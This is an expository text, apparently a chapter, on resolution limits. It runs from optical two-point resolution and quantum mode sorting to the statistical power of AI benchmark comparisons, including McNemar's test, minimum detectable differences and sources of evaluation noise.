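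Helstrom had assumed that the observer knew the separation. Shahram and Milanfar (2004), in *Imaging Below the Diffraction Limit*, estimated it from the data, and in some versions estimated the brightness of each source as well. Not knowing the brightnesses made little difference to the smallest separation their test could detect. They also found that a slightly unequal pair was easier to detect than an equal one, although unequal pairs are harder for the eye. An unequal pair makes the spot lopsided, which a single source cannot do. The lopsidedness helps only if the observer knows the midpoint between the sources. Otherwise, a single source slightly to one side could explain much of it.

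Kulaitis and colleagues define an instrument's resolution as the separation d at which the best test with a false-alarm rate of α detects the pair with probability 1 − β. They place the single source midway between the two sources of the pair because this is the hardest case. If the pair were centred anywhere else, the whole spot would shift, giving the observer another clue.

Under this definition, an instrument's resolution is defined only once someone chooses the error rates. If the observer tolerates no false alarms or no misses, no separation is wide enough. If both error rates can be 50%, the smallest resolvable separation is zero, because a coin toss achieves those rates.

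### Why halving the separation takes 16 times the light

Let h(x) be the blur of a single source, with a total area of 1. Two half-strength copies, one moved left by d/2 and the other moved right by d/2, add up to

½h(x − d/2) + ½h(x + d/2) ≈ h(x) + (d²/8) h″(x)

Moving one copy changes the brightness at any point by an amount proportional to d, and moving the other copy the opposite way cancels that change. The remaining difference is proportional to d² and depends on h″, the curvature of the blur. It makes the spot slightly dimmer at the centre and slightly brighter at the sides.

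If the camera collects t photons on average, a bin of width Δx expects t h Δx of them from a single source. A pair changes that by t(d²/8)h″Δx, while shot noise varies the count by about √(t h Δx). Dividing the change by the noise in each bin, squaring, adding up all the bins and taking the square root gives the strength of the evidence:

signal/noise = (d²/8) √(t ∫ (h″)²/h dx)

The test meets its error rates when this ratio reaches z_α + z_β, where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves the chosen error rate in one tail of a normal curve. It is 1.645 for an error rate of 5%. Solving for d gives the result of Kulaitis and colleagues:

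d ≈ √(8(z_α + z_β)) × (t ∫ (h″)²/h dx)^(−1/4)

The smallest resolvable separation, d, thus shrinks only as the fourth root of the photon count. Halving d cuts the signal to a quarter, and because the signal-to-noise ratio grows as the square root of the photon count, the observer needs 16 times as many photons to compensate.

For a blur in the shape of a normal curve, a common approximation to the Airy disk, and with both error rates at 5%, the formula becomes

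d ≈ 1.83 t^(−1/4) × the spot's width at half its peak brightness

The choice of error rates has a modest effect on the separation. The factor is 1.62 for error rates of 10% and 2.18 for error rates of 1%, so making both kinds of error ten times rarer widens the separation by only about a third. Losing half the photons to an inefficient detector widens it by 19%.

The detectable separation d is still proportional to the width of the blur, as it was for Rayleigh. A telescope with twice the aperture has a blur half as wide and collects four times as much light from a star in the same time. Doubling the aperture therefore shrinks d by a factor of about 2.8, compared with 2 under Rayleigh's rule.

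The table applies the formula to the 100-millimetre telescope, assuming perfectly steady air and no stray light. The telescope's spot for a single star is 1.17 arcseconds wide at half its peak brightness, and its Rayleigh separation is 1.38 arcseconds. The last column shows how much wider the spot is for a pair at the given separation than for a single star.

| Photons | Separation detected with 5% errors | Widening of the spot |
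|---|---|---|
| 625 | 0.43″ | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.21″ | 2.3% |
| 160,000 | 0.11″ | 0.6% |

Light is rarely scarce for such stars. By a rough estimate, a sixth-magnitude star sends a few hundred thousand visible photons into a 100-millimetre telescope every second. The more serious difficulty, shown in the last column, is that an observer looking for a pair 0.11 arcseconds apart must know the width of a single star's blur to much better than 0.6%, because an error of that size looks like a second star. *A mathematical theory of super-resolution and two-point resolution* (2022) points out that nobody ever knows the exact shape of this blur, the point spread function. Collecting more photons only makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer if the assumed blur is wrong.

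A few dozen photons are enough to tell two sources from one at the Rayleigh separation. Kulaitis and colleagues put both error rates at 1.33% with 10 photons and at about one in three million with 50. These figures are too optimistic because they come from the formula above, which assumes that d is small compared with the blur. Kulaitis and colleagues recommend the formula only for about 500 photons or more. In their simulations with 20 photons, the test needed a separation about 15% wider than the formula predicted. Calculating the likelihood ratio directly, for the same blur at the Rayleigh separation, gives errors of roughly 7% with 10 photons and under 0.1% with 50.

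The fourth root also depends on the kind of noise. If a camera's electronics add the same amount of noise to every bin, and this outweighs the shot noise, the detectable separation is inversely proportional to the square root of the light, so four times as much light halves it. Many image-processing methods assume constant noise, but Kulaitis and colleagues consider it a poor model for microscopes at very small scales, where photons are few and shot noise dominates.

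The derivation also requires some light everywhere in the image. A perfect Airy pattern has completely dark rings, and a single photon in one of them would rule out a lone star. In a real image, some stray light falls in the rings, so a photon there doesn't rule out a lone star.

### Locating one source at a time

Finding the position of a single source is much easier than telling one source from two. When a single source moves by a small distance, its whole blur moves with it, and the brightness changes in proportion to that distance. No second copy moves the other way to cancel the change. For a blur in the shape of a normal curve with standard deviation σ, the error in the position is

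position error = σ/√N

where N is the number of photons. As with the standard error of a benchmark score, halving this error takes four times the data, not 16. With 10,000 photons, the 100-millimetre telescope could fix the position of a lone star to about 0.005 arcseconds, about forty times finer than the closest pair it could detect with the same light.

*A Novel Resolution Measure for Optical Microscopes* (Ram, Ward and Ober, 2006) calculates how precisely a microscope can measure the distance between two glowing molecules. It assumes 600-nanometre light, a high-quality lens and 2,500 photons from each molecule. The Rayleigh separation for that light and lens is about 250 nanometres. When the molecules are 200 nanometres apart, the error is at best 2.5 nanometres. When they are 10 nanometres apart, it is at best 7.9 nanometres, almost as large as the distance being measured.

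If the same two molecules shone one after the other, the microscope could locate each separately. The blur has a standard deviation of about 90 nanometres, so 2,500 photons from each molecule would give its position a standard error of 90/√2,500 = 1.8 nanometres. The distance between them would have an error of about 2.5 nanometres, however close together they were.

For some super-resolution microscopes, biologists label the structure they want to see with fluorescent molecules that they can switch on and off. Weak light switches on a few at random, far enough apart that their blurs do not overlap. A camera records the spots, a computer finds the centre of each, and the molecules go dark again. After thousands of rounds, the computer combines the positions into one picture. The lens still blurs every molecule as much as before, but the microscope no longer has to separate two overlapping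 blurs.

In STED microscopy, a second, ring-shaped laser beam switches off the molecules around a small central area, so only those in the centre shine. The microscope scans this area across the sample. Experimenters have reached resolutions of about 2.4 nanometres. A stronger ring makes the central area smaller but leaves fewer molecules shining, and by the fourth-root law, the loss of photons offsets part of the gain in resolution. Kulaitis and colleagues consider a typical case in which the central area becomes six times narrower and the number of photons falls to about a sixth. The resolution then improves by a factor of 6 ÷ 6^(1/4), or about 3.8, which agrees well with experiments.

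In 2014 Eric Betzig, Stefan Hell and William Moerner shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for super-resolution microscopy. Their methods distinguish neighboring molecules by switching some of them off, which astronomers can't do with double stars.

### Sorting light by its shape

The fourth-root law applies to a camera, which records where each photon lands. Tsang, Nair and Lu (2016), in *Quantum Theory of Superresolution for Two Incoherent Optical Point Sources*, asked whether another measurement of the same light could do better. They found that a camera loses almost all the information about a very small separation, though the light still contains it.

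Each photon reaches the image as a wave ψ(x), whose square is the blur h(x). For a source displaced by d/2 to one side or the other, the wave is approximately

ψ(x ± d/2) ≈ ψ(x) ± (d/2) ψ′(x)

The main part, ψ, is a single hump. The small added part, ψ′, has two lobes, one positive and one negative. Physicists call these shapes modes, and optical devices can separate them, sending light in the hump to one detector and light in the two-lobed shape to another. A single source at the centre sends all its photons to the first detector. Two sources, one on either side of the centre, each send a small fraction of their photons to the second. Because the sources shine independently, these contributions add instead of cancelling, even though the sources are displaced in opposite directions.

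In a camera image, the few photons in the two-lobed mode land in the same area as the many in the hump, and the hump's shot noise hides them. Sorting the photons by mode before counting them removes this background.

For a blur in the shape of a normal curve, the fraction of photons outside the hump mode is

1 − exp(−d²/16σ²) ≈ d²/(16σ²)

With a perfect device, a single photon outside the hump mode would prove that there were two sources. To have a 95% chance of detecting at least one such photon, the observer needs an average of three, so N d²/(16σ²) = 3 and d = 6.9σ/√N. With 10,000 photons, that separation is 0.03 times the width of the spot at half its peak brightness, compared with 0.18 for a camera. With this device, the smallest detectable separation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of photons, as is the error in locating a single source.

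Tsang and colleagues mainly studied how precisely an observer can measure the separation of a known pair. They used Fisher information, a number whose inverse is the smallest possible variance of an unbiased estimate. For N photons and the same blur, it is

camera: N d²/(8σ⁴), when d is much smaller than σ

mode sorting: N/(4σ²), at every separation

The camera's information falls to zero as the sources approach each other, which the paper calls "Rayleigh's curse". When the separation is a tenth of σ, a camera retains only 0.5% of the information. The paper also proves that no measurement allowed by quantum mechanics can extract more than N/(4σ²), so sorting the modes is the best possible method.

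Helstrom had come close to this result in 1973, when he worked out the ideal quantum measurement for deciding between one source and two. But he thought it "cannot be carried out by any known apparatus", and he did not show how much better it would be than ordinary imaging. According to *Resolving starlight* (Tsang, 2020), physicists had nearly forgotten this part of Helstrom's work when the 2016 result revived the subject.

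### Conditions and objections

The 2016 calculation assumes that the two sources shine independently and that their light is weak, with far less than one photon arriving during the short time over which the light wave stays regular. Starlight and fluorescence meet both conditions. Some physicists argued that the advantage would disappear if the two sources were even partly in step. Others disputed this and found that it disappears only when the sources are strongly correlated. Tsang considers the dispute irrelevant to astronomy and fluorescence microscopy, where the sources are independent.

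In practice, the device must also point exactly at the midpoint of the pair. A single star half a separation off centre sends the same fraction of its photons outside the hump mode as a centred pair does, so the observer would report a double star that did not exist. Tsang replies that a camera locates the midpoint well, and that astronomers often know it already from earlier images. If they do not, they can use some of the photons to find it. One group calculated that mode sorting would still be considerably better than a camera given the same total number of photons.

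The advantage is smaller for stars of unequal brightness, because the observer then has to measure the difference in brightness as well as the separation. In *A modern description of Rayleigh's criterion*, Zhou and Jiang (2018) proved a general limit for more complicated objects. If an object is much smaller than the blur, a suitable measurement can determine how widely its light is spread around its centre, without the usual loss of precision as the object shrinks. For two equal sources, this spread gives the separation. But information about finer detail, such as whether the object is lopsided or has three parts, still falls to zero as the object shrinks. It falls more slowly with mode sorting than with a camera, so mode sorting remains the better method, but it can't produce a sharp picture of an arbitrary object.

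Observers who use a camera again face a limit close to Rayleigh's when the field is crowded. Chen and Moitra show that a reasonable number of photons is enough to locate any fixed number of sources, even if they are close together. As the number of sources grows, the separation between neighbours becomes critical. Above 1.53 λ/D, the number of photons needed grows at a manageable rate. Below about 1.15 λ/D, some arrangements need a number that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of sources. The true boundary lies between these values, as does Rayleigh's 1.22 λ/D, although he chose it for a different reason.

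### Experiments with mode sorting

Several groups tested the idea soon after 2016. Weng-Kian Tham, Hugo Ferretti and Aephraim Steinberg placed a glass plate in the image to shift the light wave by half a wavelength on one side, then passed the light into a thin optical fibre. The fibre accepted light in two lobes and rejected the hump. The mean squared error of their measured separations was about five times the quantum limit, but still much lower than a camera's. Another group used a hologram to sort the light and came within a factor of two of the limit, but they counted only the light that the hologram redirected, a small part of the total. A fairer count would include the lost photons, since a camera would have recorded most of them.

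Shringarpure, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evidence-Based Sub-Rayleigh Source Discrimination*, tested the original decision between one source and two. They used two independent infrared lasers, which they could turn on separately or together, and a commercial device that sorted the light into modes. Misalignment and manufacturing defects make real sorters leak some light from one mode into another, so the researchers moved each laser across the field beforehand and recorded the device's response at every position.

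They then compared three hypotheses: the first laser alone, the second laser alone, or both. For each hypothesis, they divided its probability after seeing the data by its probability before, and treated a ratio above 1 as evidence in its favour, without using a significance level. The analysis allowed for an unknown midpoint, separation and relative brightness. They identified the correct hypothesis in all three cases, with a probability close to 1.

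For these beams, the paper gives a Rayleigh limit of about 327 micrometres. The researchers calculate that their device could tell one source from two sources about 6 micrometres apart with an error rate of 0.1%. This figure comes from a formula and simulations based on the recorded calibration, not from real pairs at that distance. They did use measured data to estimate the separation of a real pair 19.6 micrometres apart, about 6% of the Rayleigh limit, but they searched only within a few micrometres of the value they already knew.

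Comparing 6 with 327 micrometres exaggerates the advantage over a camera, because the Rayleigh limit does not account for the amount of light. By the fourth-root law, an ideal camera whose blur is known exactly would need roughly a billion photons to match the 6 micrometres. A one-microwatt infrared beam delivers that many in well under a millisecond.

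## From test-set size to a minimum detectable difference

Like an optical instrument, a benchmark has a definite resolution only after someone chooses a criterion, in this case a statistical test and two error rates. Statisticians worked out the formulas for this resolution long before language models existed, but people who ranked those models mostly compared raw scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) described a "highest number is best" mentality, in which researchers bold the top score without necessarily testing whether its lead could be chance.

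Miller invented two models, Dreadnought and Galleon, to show how comparing scores alone can mislead. Dreadnought beats Galleon by 3.1 points on 164 programming tasks and by 2.7 points on 2,500 school mathematics questions, but loses by 2.5 points on 5,000 harder mathematics questions. The standard errors of these gaps are 2.1, 1.7 and 0.7 points, so only Galleon's win is too large to attribute to chance, even though Dreadnought wins two of the three tests. The standard error on the school questions is large for such a long test because they consist of 250 problems, each in ten languages.

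### Questions that only one model gets right

The usual test for such a gap comes from psychology. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave formulas for comparing two correlated percentages, such as those from the same people taking two tests. In AI evaluation, the percentages are correlated because two models take the same test. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, call McNemar's test the standard one for this comparison.

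Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on the same 720 and wrong on the same 120. Only A is right on another 95, and only B is right on the remaining 65. A scores 81.5% and B 78.5%, a gap of 3 percentage points.

The 840 questions on which the models did equally well contribute nothing to the gap. All of it comes from the other 160, which statisticians call discordant. If the models were equally good, each discordant question would be like a coin toss, as likely to favour A as B. Write b for the number that favour A and c for the number that favour B. For fair tosses, the difference b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c), so McNemar's statistic is

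z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

Here z = 30/√160 = 2.37. Equally good models would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 1.8% of the time. This probability, the p-value, is below the customary 5%, so the gap is significant.

### Deriving the minimum detectable difference

McNemar's test judges a gap after the models have taken the test. An evaluator planning a benchmark wants to know beforehand how small a gap it could find. The derivation starts with a single question. Let Dᵢ be A's score on question i minus B's score on the same question. With right-or-wrong marking, Dᵢ is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The gap between the two totals is the average of these differences:

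gap = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N)/N

Write σ_D for the standard deviation of Dᵢ from one question to the next. It includes the chance in which questions the test contains and the chance in how the models answer them. If the questions are independent, the variance of the sum is Nσ_D². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ_D²/N. The standard error of the gap is the square root:

standard error = σ_D/√N

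On a long test, the gap is approximately normally distributed. If the models are equally good, the distribution is centred on zero, and 5% of it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, half on each side. An evaluator who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore reports a difference when the gap exceeds 1.96 σ_D/√N in either direction.

Now suppose that A is truly better by an amount δ. The curve is then centred on δ. If δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half the curve would fall short of the threshold and the evaluator would miss the difference half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, only 20% of the curve may fall short, so the centre must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

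δ = (1.96 + 0.84) σ_D/√N = 2.80 σ_D/√N

Miller and Kotawala both arrive at this formula. Kotawala says Miller's version is for models that answer different questions, but Miller derives it for models that answer the same questions. The two versions are identical when each model is run once.

Stricter error rates raise the multiplier only moderately, from 2.80 to 3.24 for 90% power, or to 3.42 for a 1% significance level with 80% power. The evaluator has to estimate σ_D in advance, usually from earlier models' results on the same or a similar test.

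### Why shared questions help

For right-or-wrong scores, σ_D depends on the two models' accuracies, p_A and p_B, and on the correlation ρ between their answers:

σ_D² = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

The first two terms are the variances of the two models' scores on a single question. The third is the variation they share. If A and B tend to get the same questions right, ρ is positive, and a test that happens to be easy raises both scores, so the gap between them hardly changes. When the models answer different questions, the third term is zero and no shared variation cancels.

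If both models have the same accuracy p, the formula shrinks to

σ_D² = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of questions needed for a given gap. In 40 comparisons of real models, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number by a median factor of about 2.15.

For equally good models, σ_D² is also the share of questions on which they disagree. Two models at 80% with ρ = 0.5 have σ_D² = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.16, so they disagree on 16% of questions and σ_D is 0.4. The table gives results for such a pair in percentage points. The last test length, 12,032 questions, is that of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects.

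| Questions | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap | Minimum detectable difference | The same, if each model answers its own questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 15.8 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 12,032 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

A 100-question test can reliably compare two models only if their scores are far apart. For this pair, the smallest difference that even MMLU-Pro can detect is one point, and detecting a half-point difference would take about 50,000 questions.

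The minimum detectable difference depends on the pair of models as well as the benchmark. Two versions of one model might have a correlation of 0.9, and their minimum detectable difference on 1,000 questions would then be 1.6 points, less than half the value in the table. The correlation ρ can reach 1 only if the two accuracies are equal, because a model with a higher score must correctly answer at least one question that the other gets wrong. For accuracies of 65% and 60%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.90.

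A reader who sees only two total scores cannot work out ρ. Miller therefore recommends that researchers publish the gap between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation.

### How many questions a gap needs

Turned round, the formula gives the number of questions needed to detect a chosen gap δ:

N = (2.80 σ_D/δ)² = 7.85 σ_D²/δ²

Suppose an evaluator expects one model to score 65% and another 60%, with ρ = 0.3. The single-question variances are 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, and the shared term is 2 × 0.3 × √(0.2275 × 0.24) = 0.1402. So σ_D² is 0.3273, and the test needs N = 7.85 × 0.3273/0.05² = 1,028 questions. If the models answered separate sets of questions, each set would need 1,468.

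R. J. Connor had published a sample-size formula for McNemar's test in 1987. It is slightly more careful. The spread of Dᵢ is a little larger when the models are equal than when they differ by δ, so Connor used the first spread for the false-alarm part and the second for the power part. If d is the share of discordant questions, then

N = [(1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))/δ]²

For the same two models, the R code that Zarathu publishes for Connor's formula gives 1,034 questions, six more than the simpler version. The difference matters only for large gaps. In Zarathu's example, where one side wins 45% of the pairs and the other 5%, Connor's formula gives 23 pairs and the simpler one gives 17. According to the statistical software company SAS, Connor's approximation tends to slightly overestimate the number needed.

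Kotawala checked the simpler formula against real answers from three pairs of models whose scores differed by 6 to 10 points. For each pair he calculated N, then drew 1,000 random samples of N questions from the benchmark and applied McNemar's test to each. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%.

Small gaps take many questions to detect because N is proportional to 1/δ². Detecting a true gap of 0.8 points, as on Kotawala's leaderboard, takes about 21,000 questions when ρ = 0.5 and about 4,200 when ρ = 0.9.

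### Significant but below the minimum

The 3-point gap between A and B on 1,000 questions was significant, even though the minimum detectable difference for that test is 3.5 points. These results are consistent. The observed gap was significant because equally good models would rarely produce one so large. The minimum detectable difference describes how often a true gap would be detected: a true gap of 3.5 points would produce a significant result in four out of five future tests of the same kind.

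Any observed gap between 1.96 and 2.80 standard errors is in this position. If the true gap between A and B is 3 points, a test with 1,000 new questions would detect it about two times in three, so the evaluator was somewhat lucky to detect it. That luck doesn't weaken the evidence that A and B differ, but a repeat of the comparison that finds no significant gap would not refute the first result.

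Kotawala reports that two small open models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a 10,042-question test of common-sense sentence completion. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the customary threshold of 0.05. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would require about twice as many questions.

Kotawala turns this comparison into a "resolution ratio", the actual number of questions divided by the number that the observed gap would require. The ratio is a convenient measure of how far a leaderboard falls short, but for a single pair it holds no more information than the p-value, as he acknowledges. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a ratio of about one half on any benchmark. Card and colleagues warn against the related habit of calculating a test's power from the gap it observed. An observed gap is noisy, and one that reached significance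 is probably larger than the true gap. An evaluator can avoid this circularity by calculating a minimum detectable difference from earlier data.

### Too little power in 2020

Significant results from short tests exaggerate the true gap between models. Suppose A is truly 1 point better than B on the 1,000-question test. The measured gap would reach significance about 12% of the time. Each significant gap would be at least 2.5 points, or two and a half times the true gap, and about one in forty would put the weaker model ahead. If researchers publish only their significant gains, readers will see the exaggerated ones.

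Card and colleagues looked for this problem in language-processing research as of 2020. They studied GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests on which researchers competed for the top score. For each test, they used the rate at which strong systems agreed with one another to estimate the minimum detectable difference from the best system of the day. They then compared that difference with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

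On three of the tests, the average claimed gain was well below the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. On WNLI, with 147 items, that minimum was 5.3 points and the average gain was 1.7. On MRPC, with 1,725 items, the figures were 1.6 and 0.6 points, and on SST-2, with 1,821 items, they were 1.0 and 0.6. The longer tests did better. On MNLI, with nearly 10,000 items, the minimum was 0.7 points and the average gain was about 1.0.

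Most of the papers reported no significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% of the gains would have been significant if tested. Low power was also a problem outside GLUE. A typical translation test of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a difference of one point in BLEU, a common measure of translation quality. Studies that used human ratings most often had three people rate each of 100 items, which was too few unless the difference between systems was large.

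These findings describe systems that today's models far outperform, on tests where the best scores had already passed 90%. But they explain why Miller's advice four years later was mostly to apply standard methods from other sciences to evaluations that still lacked error bars.

Miller also suggested that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions. He based this on an example in which two models receive partial-credit scores, spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. He calculated that detecting a 3-point gap would take 969 questions, but he used σ_D² = 1/9. His assumptions actually give 1/12, which reduces the number to about 727. The advice is still reasonable, though 1,000 questions may be too few for right-or-wrong scores. Detecting a 3-point gap between the two models in the table above takes about 1,400.

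### Are the questions a sample?

People write or collect a benchmark's questions and keep the ones they like, but every formula so far treats those questions as a random sample. Miller calls the population they represent hypothetical, infinite and unseen. A critic can fairly object that a standard error measures nothing when the population is imaginary.

On this view a benchmark is a fixed list of questions. A got 815 of the 1,000 right and B got 785, and if both models always give the same answers, A's lead of 30 is an exact count. If the models answer partly at random, some uncertainty remains, but asking the same questions many times would remove it. This view suits someone who cares only about those questions, such as a company that has listed the 200 forms its software must process. The result shows that A did better on this list, but not that A is better at mathematics, or even that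 A would do better on another list by the same people.

Others hold that the claim is about questions that were not on the test. Someone who reads that A leads on a mathematics benchmark wants to know how A will do on new problems, since the answers to the benchmark's 1,000 problems are already known. The formulas can be used to predict this if the new problems resemble the old ones as closely as two random samples from one source would. They support predictions about similar questions, but not about a different subject or kind of task.

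In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analyse the answers of 22 models. They treat these as two legitimate quantities and ask evaluators to say which one they mean. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider body of similar questions. *New Report*, a summary of the work by the US standards agency NIST, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √N, is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, so an evaluator who uses it for benchmark accuracy will miss real differences on that test.

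Survey statisticians have a formula that joins the two views. When someone draws n questions at random from a finite pool of M, the standard error from the choice of questions shrinks by a factor of

√(1 − n/M)

If the pool is far larger than the sample, the factor is close to 1 and the usual formula holds. The factor falls to 0.71 if the evaluator uses half the pool, and to zero if the evaluator uses all of it, which is the fixed-list view. The dispute is therefore about M, the number of questions the claim covers.

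The correction can be large. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school mathematics problems generated by computer from templates by changing names and numbers. A 100-problem test drawn from 10 templates has a standard error of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for a test drawn from 100 templates, because variants of one template are nearly the same question. Qiu used a small pilot to predict the ratio of these two standard errors. The textbook formula, which assumes an endless supply of templates, gave 2.8. Allowing for the finite pool gave 3.5, which matched the ratio measured on problems outside the pilot.

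The templates also raise the question of what N should count. A test can pool every difference between two models, across all subjects, questions and prompt wordings, as if each were independent. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues that such a test supports conclusions only about those particular subjects, questions and wordings. To draw conclusions about new subjects, an evaluator should average the differences within each subject and treat the subjects as the sample. On a benchmark like MMLU-Pro, N would then be the number of subjects (14) rather than the number of questions (12,032).

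The strict position is sound, but few leaderboard readers want to know how models would compare on a fifteenth subject. Most want to know how they would compare on further questions in the same subjects, and the sampling formulas are a reasonable guide to that. Because real questions are not a random sample, the minimum detectable difference is best treated as the smallest gap a test could resolve under favourable conditions.

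### When the normal curve fails

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve. By the central limit theorem (CLT), this curve describes average scores well on long tests, but it describes them badly on short ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, for models whose true accuracy was known, and checked how often a normal-curve 95% interval contained the true value. The interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

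The formula √(p(1 − p)/N) fails most clearly when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions on a short test correctly, the standard error comes out as zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval, a 1927 formula designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100% for this model. A Bayesian interval that treats every accuracy as equally likely before the test, then updates on the results, runs from 84% to 99.9%.

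Even when the simulations compared two models on the same questions, intervals for the gap based on the normal curve still contained the true value too rarely on short tests. So did intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that redraws questions at random from the test. Only the Bayesian intervals were reliable at every test length.

McNemar's test is more reliable. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 situations with 10 to 100 pairs. The ordinary version, which uses the normal curve, often exceeded the intended 5%, but its rate never rose above 5.4%. This is consistent with the results of Bowyer and colleagues, who studied a different case. Fagerland and colleagues counted false alarms for equally matched pairs, and McNemar's formula uses the spread that equality would produce. Bowyer and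 colleagues examined intervals for models of every ability, often far apart, and those intervals use the observed spread, which can be far too small on a short test.

Many textbooks recommend an exact version of McNemar's test for small samples. It replaces the normal curve with the actual probabilities of b + c coin tosses. Fagerland and colleagues found it far too cautious. Even with 100 pairs, its false-alarm rate was barely above 3%, so it misses real differences. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in any situation they tested. To detect a 15-point difference with 80% power, the mid-p test needed about 104 pairs on average and the exact test 113.

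The choice of test version can decide whether a difference is significant at the 0.05 level. In one reanalysed medical study, 21 children had their airways tested before and after a transplant. Seven children developed a problem and one no longer had it. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.034, the mid-p version 0.039 and the exact version 0.070.

Bowyer and colleagues deliberately set no minimum test-set size at which the normal approximation is safe to use, because it depends on the scores and on the comparison. Kotawala simulated pairs of models on 500 questions and found that five versions of the paired test, including the exact test and the bootstrap, all kept their false-alarm rates within about one percentage point of 5%. When comparing two models, the number of discordant questions matters more than the test-set size. If two versions of one model disagree on 1% of 500 questions,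 the exact test uses only those five. Even if all five favour the same version, the exact p-value is 0.0625, so the test cannot find a significant difference at the 5% level.

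## 2024 to 2026: measuring and reducing the noise

The minimum detectable difference depends on σ_D, the spread of the question-by-question differences between two models. An evaluator can calculate σ_D from the models' answers, but it combines several sources of random variation, some of which can be reduced without adding questions. Researchers began to measure these sources separately in 2024.

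In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model ten times, changing only the seed, which sets the random values a model starts from. Because all ten models came from one recipe, the differences between their scores are noise for anyone comparing recipes. The standard deviation of the scores, averaged over the course of training, was 0.21 points on HellaSwag (10,042 questions), 1.11 on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and 2.15 on COPA (100 questions).

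Madaan and colleagues write that this spread between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval of a single score. Their comparison makes the spread look smaller than it is, because it sets one standard deviation against a margin of 1.96 standard errors. The spread exceeds one standard error on 5 of the 14 tests they list. On one of these, a 14,042-question test of general knowledge called MMLU, the spread is 0.57 points and the standard error is 0.37. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) made the same comparison for fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training, and found variation between runs roughly twice as large as the usual error bar.

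Anyone comparing training methods has to allow for this noise, but a buyer choosing between two finished models does not, because those models won't be retrained. The ten models also answered the same questions, so their scores could not be used to measure how much results depend on the choice of questions.

### Data noise and prediction noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated data noise from prediction noise. Data noise comes from which questions are in the test, and prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs.

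Suppose that a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ. A single answer to that question has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the probabilities themselves vary from question to question. For a question picked at random,

total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance. If a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 50% chance on the rest, its average score is 70%. The data variance is 0.2² = 0.04, and the prediction variance is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. They add up to 0.21, which is 0.7 × 0.3, the usual variance for a model that scores 70%.

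For two models that answer the same questions, the differences Dᵢ split in the same way:

σ_D² = σ_data² + σ_pred²

Here σ_data² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' probabilities, and σ_pred² is the sum of the two models' prediction variances. Pairing reduces only σ_data², because the random variation in one model's answers is independent of that in the other's.

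If each model answers each of N questions K times and the evaluator averages the results, then

standard error = √((σ_data² + σ_pred²/K)/N)

More answers reduce only the prediction noise, while more questions reduce both parts.

Measuring the data variance and the prediction noise separately takes at least two answers per question. The variance of the questions' average scores overestimates the data variance, because an average over K answers still contains some prediction noise, σ_pred²/K, which the evaluator has to subtract. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers to each. Without the correction, his estimate of the data variance was about 70% off, even when he resampled the problems to make a test of 2,000.

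### Noise between real models

Wang compared every pair of models on many benchmarks, using millions of answers from public leaderboards and his own experiments. He left out pairs more than five standard errors apart, since it is clear which of those models is better.

In most cases the prediction noise was larger than the data noise. On MATH500, where he had about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem, its standard error was about twice as large. Models with similar total scores tend to do badly on the same questions, which he attributes to similar training data and methods. The remaining differences between them come mostly from chance variation in their answers.

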